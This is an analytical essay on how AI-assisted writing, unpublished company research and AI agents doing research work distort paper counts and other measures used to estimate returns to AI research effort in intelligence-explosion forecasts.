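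For a paper count, the increase in the datasets track matters more than the higher level among position papers. Someone can produce an opinion piece with a language model in an afternoon, but a paper about a new dataset may require months of data collection even if AI wrote all the prose. A text detector cannot show whether a researcher used AI to save a week of writing or did no research at all.

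Other conferences have looked for clearer evidence of careless AI use. ICLR (2026) says that many submissions in its 2026 review process cited works that do not exist. An automated system searched for these false references, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and the organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain one. Including all other violations, ICLR rejected 779 submissions without review, or 4 per cent of the total. ICML can respond to a low-quality AI-generated paper by rejecting everything that any of the paper's authors submitted. AAAI removed about a fifth of its submissions for breaking its rules before review began, but it doesn't say how many of these cases involved AI.

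Papers that took almost no human labour distort a paper count the most. If such papers went from none to 10 per cent of the total within a year, the count would grow by 11 per cent even if human effort did not change. Confirmed cases at ICLR are still well below that share, but the checks find only papers with false references left in the text.

### The effect on r

If AI assistance makes the number of papers grow faster than human effort, estimates of r for human effort are too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.89 for language models, with the number of papers growing at about 0.58 a year. If AI assistance accounted for 0.14 of that growth, equivalent to the 15 per cent that one study estimated for 2023, human effort grew at only 0.44 a year and r would be 2.5.

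This correction would be too large for a longer period. A total gain of 36 per cent spread over ten years is only 0.03 a year, which would raise r from 1.89 to 2.0. The author counts for the other software fields in the 2024 study end in 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT could have had much effect on them. The error will matter more as forecasters extend these series, particularly if they use short recent periods. It affects author counts less, but newcomers with little experience and people who lend their names can still distort those counts.

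It is less clear that forecasters should correct for AI assistance at all. If an AI system writes the code and analyses the data for a paper, as a student would once have done, human labour falls but total labour stays the same. In a model of a software intelligence explosion, research effort includes work by AI systems, so the relevant input is total labour, which the uncorrected paper count measures correctly. Using the higher r for human effort in such a model would count the AI contribution twice, first as human productivity and again as additional labour.

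Researchers have always had tools that save time, such as search engines and software libraries, and nobody counts these as researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues think that the largest effect of language models by mid-2024 was probably on writing. Faster writing produces more papers without adding much to the research that makes AI software more efficient. In that case the extra papers inflate the count, and it is right to correct for them.

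How a forecaster should treat the AI systems' contribution therefore depends on what they did, which can't be determined from the number of papers. If they mostly polished English in a given year, the forecaster should subtract their effect on that year's count. If they ran experiments, their labour is part of the research input, and the past effort used to estimate r has to include AI labour in the same way as the future effort in the forecast.

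## Research inside AI companies that is never published

AI companies leave much of their research unpublished, so paper counts miss it. If this unpublished research has grown faster than published research, paper counts understate the growth of research effort, and estimates of r are too high. AI-assisted writing causes the opposite error by inflating the number of papers.

### Stricter rules on publishing

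During the 2010s, large technology companies were unusually open about AI. They hired academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, according to Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024). This changed after ChatGPT came out. Google decided in 2023 to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to share its research so widely. By February 2024, leading companies were asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether, Albergotti reported.

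In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of papers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Some papers may never appear, for instance if they contain sensitive information about the company's Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. All three articles rely on the Financial Times report, and none gives the number of papers held back.

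An embargo distorts the growth rate of paper counts only while the delay is changing. The same is true of the faster publication that followed ChatGPT's release. Papers that never appear are a bigger problem, because they bias the growth rate for as long as their share keeps rising.

Companies also reveal less about their finished models. Stanford researchers score developers each year on how much they disclose. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last (Stanford University, 2025). Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

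### Whether companies publish fewer papers

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since. The researchers suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish, and that the papers they still publish may be essentially academic research.

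Companies can publish more papers even as their share of the total falls. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If the total doubles while industry's share drops from 40 to 30 per cent, companies publish 50 per cent more papers than before.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding at top AI conferences also fell after 2020. The decline began two years before ChatGPT, so the later secrecy can't have started it. The study lists cost-cutting and the growing use of preprint servers as possible causes, and cautions that companies may be doing as much research as ever.

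Some companies still publish a lot. Google and Microsoft have published more papers on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) than any university, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Companies account for 1,425 of the 6,515 papers in that study, or 22 per cent. But Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that companies' papers had become less likely to explain how the most advanced models work. A company's paper count can therefore stay the same while its most valuable research goes unpublished.

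Many AI start-ups publish little research. John Ioannidis and colleagues studied 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, in a July 2026 preprint described by Celina Zhao in a *Science* article that the blog Roughly Daily reproduces. They looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, and found none for more than half of the companies. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had led five or more papers. The study does not count technical reports and blog posts, where many companies now announce their results, so it somewhat understates how much they publish.

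Together, the unicorns produced about one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. A count of AI papers would fall by about 0.1 per cent if they all stopped publishing, and rise by the same amount if they all doubled their research and published the same share of it as before.

### Who trains the largest models

These companies contribute far more than a thousandth of the progress, since a few firms now train nearly all the leading systems. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training computation at the time. Academic laboratories produced around 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams entirely from industry produced around 81 per cent. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone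 built 16 and universities alone built one.

Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. This most recent figure is higher still, but it covers notable models of every size and so isn't strictly comparable.

Academics have adapted by studying what companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues found that after Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT-type models more than tripled in the two years to 2021, reaching 65. Some of these papers surely helped to improve language models. But a paper on how BERT represents grammar adds as much to the count as one that halves the cost of training. If research about models has grown faster than research that makes them more efficient, the count exaggerates the growth of relevant published effort, which offsets part of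 the error from leaving out unpublished work.

The 90 per cent is also not a measure of industry's share of research effort, because some of the ideas behind a model come from people who lack the money and chips to train one.

### How hidden growth changes r

Let h be the share of all research effort that companies keep hidden, gH its growth rate, and gP the growth rate of published effort. Total effort then grows at

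gI = h gH + (1 − h) gP

In Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, for example, software grows at 1.1 a year and papers at about 0.58. The table shows what r would be if hidden effort grew as fast as OpenAI's staff (0.85), or as fast as its staff and computing combined (1.15).

| Hidden share of effort | r if hidden effort grew at 0.85 | r if hidden effort grew at 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 1.89 |
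| 10% | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| 25% | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 1.09 |

Secrecy alone does not push r below 1 in any of these cases, but it brings r almost down to 1 in the last row of the right-hand column. The error also grows each year. If hidden research grows at a rate of 1.15 and published research at 0.58, a hidden share of 25 per cent becomes 65 per cent after three years.

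The direction of the error depends on whether hidden effort grew faster than published effort, which is likely but not certain. OpenAI's growth rate of 0.85 a year covers all its employees, including the many it has hired to sell and support its products. If researchers fell from half of the staff to a third in two years, their number grew by only 0.65 a year. In that case, r would be 1.79 even if half of all effort were hidden, which is close to the original estimate.

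Companies hide output as well as effort. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which relays a report by Axios. A constant lag between internal and public models would not distort the measured growth of software, but a growing lag would. If the lag grew from three months to nine over two years, the public models would show only 18 months of progress in 24 months, and measured growth would be a quarter too low. On its own, this error makes r too low. It could cancel much of the error from hidden effort, though hardly anyone outside the companies can tell how much.

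### AI systems as research labour

Since 2025, AI models have done some of this unpublished work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" here means that Claude does the work under human supervision, at a level Anthropic calls AL4. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second.

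In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, so an eight-hour task for the system doesn't save eight hours of human work.

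None of this converts easily into a growth rate for research effort. If Anthropic's staff worked as many hours in August as in February, and Claude's 26 per cent was additional, total labour would be 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, the human labour. That rise in half a year is equivalent to growth of 0.6 a year, about as fast as the number of language-model papers grew, before counting any growth in staff. But if people handed tasks to Claude and worked correspondingly fewer hours, total labour did not rise. The true increase is presumably somewhere between the two, but the published percentage would be the same in either case.

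Neither papers nor headcounts record the work of AI agents. Agents are not on the payroll, and when their work leads to a published paper, the people who supervised them are listed as authors. Headcounts could also mislead because a company whose agents do more of the work may hire more slowly. Staff growth would then fall as research effort sped up, and the ratio method would give a rising r.

Spending on computing does include the chips that AI researchers run on, but it misses gains in software. If a company triples the chips it assigns to research agents while the agents become three times cheaper to run, it gets nine times as much AI labour for three times the spending. (This assumes that chip prices stay the same.)

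### Employment in computing jobs

Government statistics count people whether or not they publish. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measure labour, L, by the number of people in the United States who work as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists", using census data that go back to 1970. Their other input, K, is the country's stock of computing power. To estimate it, they divide each year's investment in computers by the price of computation, add up the results and subtract depreciation. They combine the two in a Cobb-Douglas function:

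Y = Z K^0.2 L^0.8

Y is AI output and Z stands for everything else that affects productivity. The weights come from American firms that sell research and development services, which in 2017 paid their employees about 80 per cent of the value they added. With these weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 74 per cent and doubling the computing raises it by 15 per cent. With the weight of 0.67 on computing that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget, doubling the computing has the larger effect, raising output by 59 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for doubling the researchers.

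Douglas and Verstyuk count papers as *output*, along with patents, chess ratings and an index they built from 8,858 machine-learning benchmarks. They report that papers and patents doubled every ten years, while computing power doubled roughly every two. They attribute the five-to-one ratio between the doubling times to computing's weight of 0.2.

The explanation predicts too much growth in papers once labour is included. One fifth of the growth rate of computing already accounts for all the growth in papers, which leaves nothing for labour, although labour has four fifths of the weight. If the number of computer scientists grew by 3 per cent a year, the formula would predict that papers double every seven and a half years, faster than they do, unless productivity fell. The fitted model also overpredicts growth, since papers mostly lie above its predictions in the early decades and below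 them in the last one. The benchmark index grows faster than the formula predicts, doubling every two and a half to three years.

Douglas and Verstyuk think part of the gap comes from their assumption that AI uses a constant share of all computing. Sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equalled 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

Their labour series has the same weakness. They accept that the occupation is much broader than AI, but argue that this is harmless as long as the number of AI researchers stays proportional to it, which it probably has not. If the occupation grew by 0.05 a year while the share working on AI rose from 1 to 4 per cent in a decade, the number of AI researchers grew by 0.19 a year. A forecaster who used the growth of the whole occupation would then get an r almost four times too high. The model provides no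 estimate of r, because it has no term for ideas getting harder to find.

Company data are narrower and probably more useful. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a database of AI companies' staff, funding and computing, and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Postings usually state the role, so the archive could show how fast demand for researchers grows relative to demand for salespeople. However, a posting may not lead to a hire, and a company that gives work to AI agents may advertise fewer jobs.

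### Lines of code

Code is an obvious alternative to papers as a measure of research effort, because programmers leave detailed records of their work. Stanford HAI put the number of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at 5.58 million in 2025, up from almost none in 2011, but few of these projects can be research.

In 2026, forecasters discussed an analysis that used lines of code as a proxy for researcher-hours. It plotted the performance of AI software against the amount of code written, and the curve flattened because the latest improvements were smaller and took more code. Critics replied that code might be a poor measure of hours, that performance might be close to a ceiling, or that the computing power available for experiments, which such an analysis assumes is fixed, might have changed.

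The analysis also put lines of code on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one. If λ = 1, output is proportional to total past effort raised to the power r, so a graph of the two is a straight line, with a slope of r, only when both are on logarithmic scales. A graph of the logarithm of performance against lines of code flattens for any value of r, even one well above the threshold. With an r of 2, for example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 lines multiplies performance by 4, but the next 1,000 lines multiply it by only 2.25.

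AI tools make paper counts a much worse measure of research effort. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise in proportion, so users may not have wanted many of the additional releases.

The gap between a rise of 180 per cent and a rise of 30 per cent, which are 1.03 and 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, is large enough to badly distort an estimate of r. Suppose that true effort on language models grew by 0.58 on that scale in a year, while AI tools multiplied the code written per hour of effort by 2.8. Someone who measured effort by code would record growth of 1.61 and estimate r at 0.68 instead of 1.89.

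Anthropic's own figures on code are also an unreliable measure of research. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code and people write as much as before, the company produces five times as much code. That does not mean it does five times as much research, because Claude leads only about a quarter of the work, and much of the code may be tests, or variants that a person would not have bothered to write.

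### What companies would have to disclose

A better measure of research effort at the leading companies would need yearly figures for each of the following:

- research staff, separate from people in sales, support and product development
- computing used for experiments, for final training runs and for AI systems that do research, in units of computation as well as dollars
- work done by those AI systems, in the hours it would have taken people, minus the hours people spent supervising and correcting it
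- the share of research projects that led to a publication, and the usual delay
- the software efficiency of the best internal models, dated to when the company had them rather than to their release

Chan and colleagues have already asked for a breakdown of spending on people and on the different uses of computing. The other items matter because they cover labour and progress that outsiders cannot observe.

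Because the ratio method uses only growth rates, companies could publish each series as an index, with 2023 set to 100, without revealing absolute numbers such as the size of their research programmes. But they would have to use the same definitions. At the moment, nobody can combine Anthropic's 26 per cent with OpenAI's research intern, since one is a share of work and the other a level of ability. An outside auditor would also have to check the ratings, especially where a company's own models produce them.

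The series would have to go back several years to be useful soon. Companies should be able to reconstruct the figures for staff and chips from payroll records and computing cluster logs. The hours of human work that AI systems replaced will be harder to reconstruct, because a company would have to estimate how long people would have taken to do the work that AI did instead.
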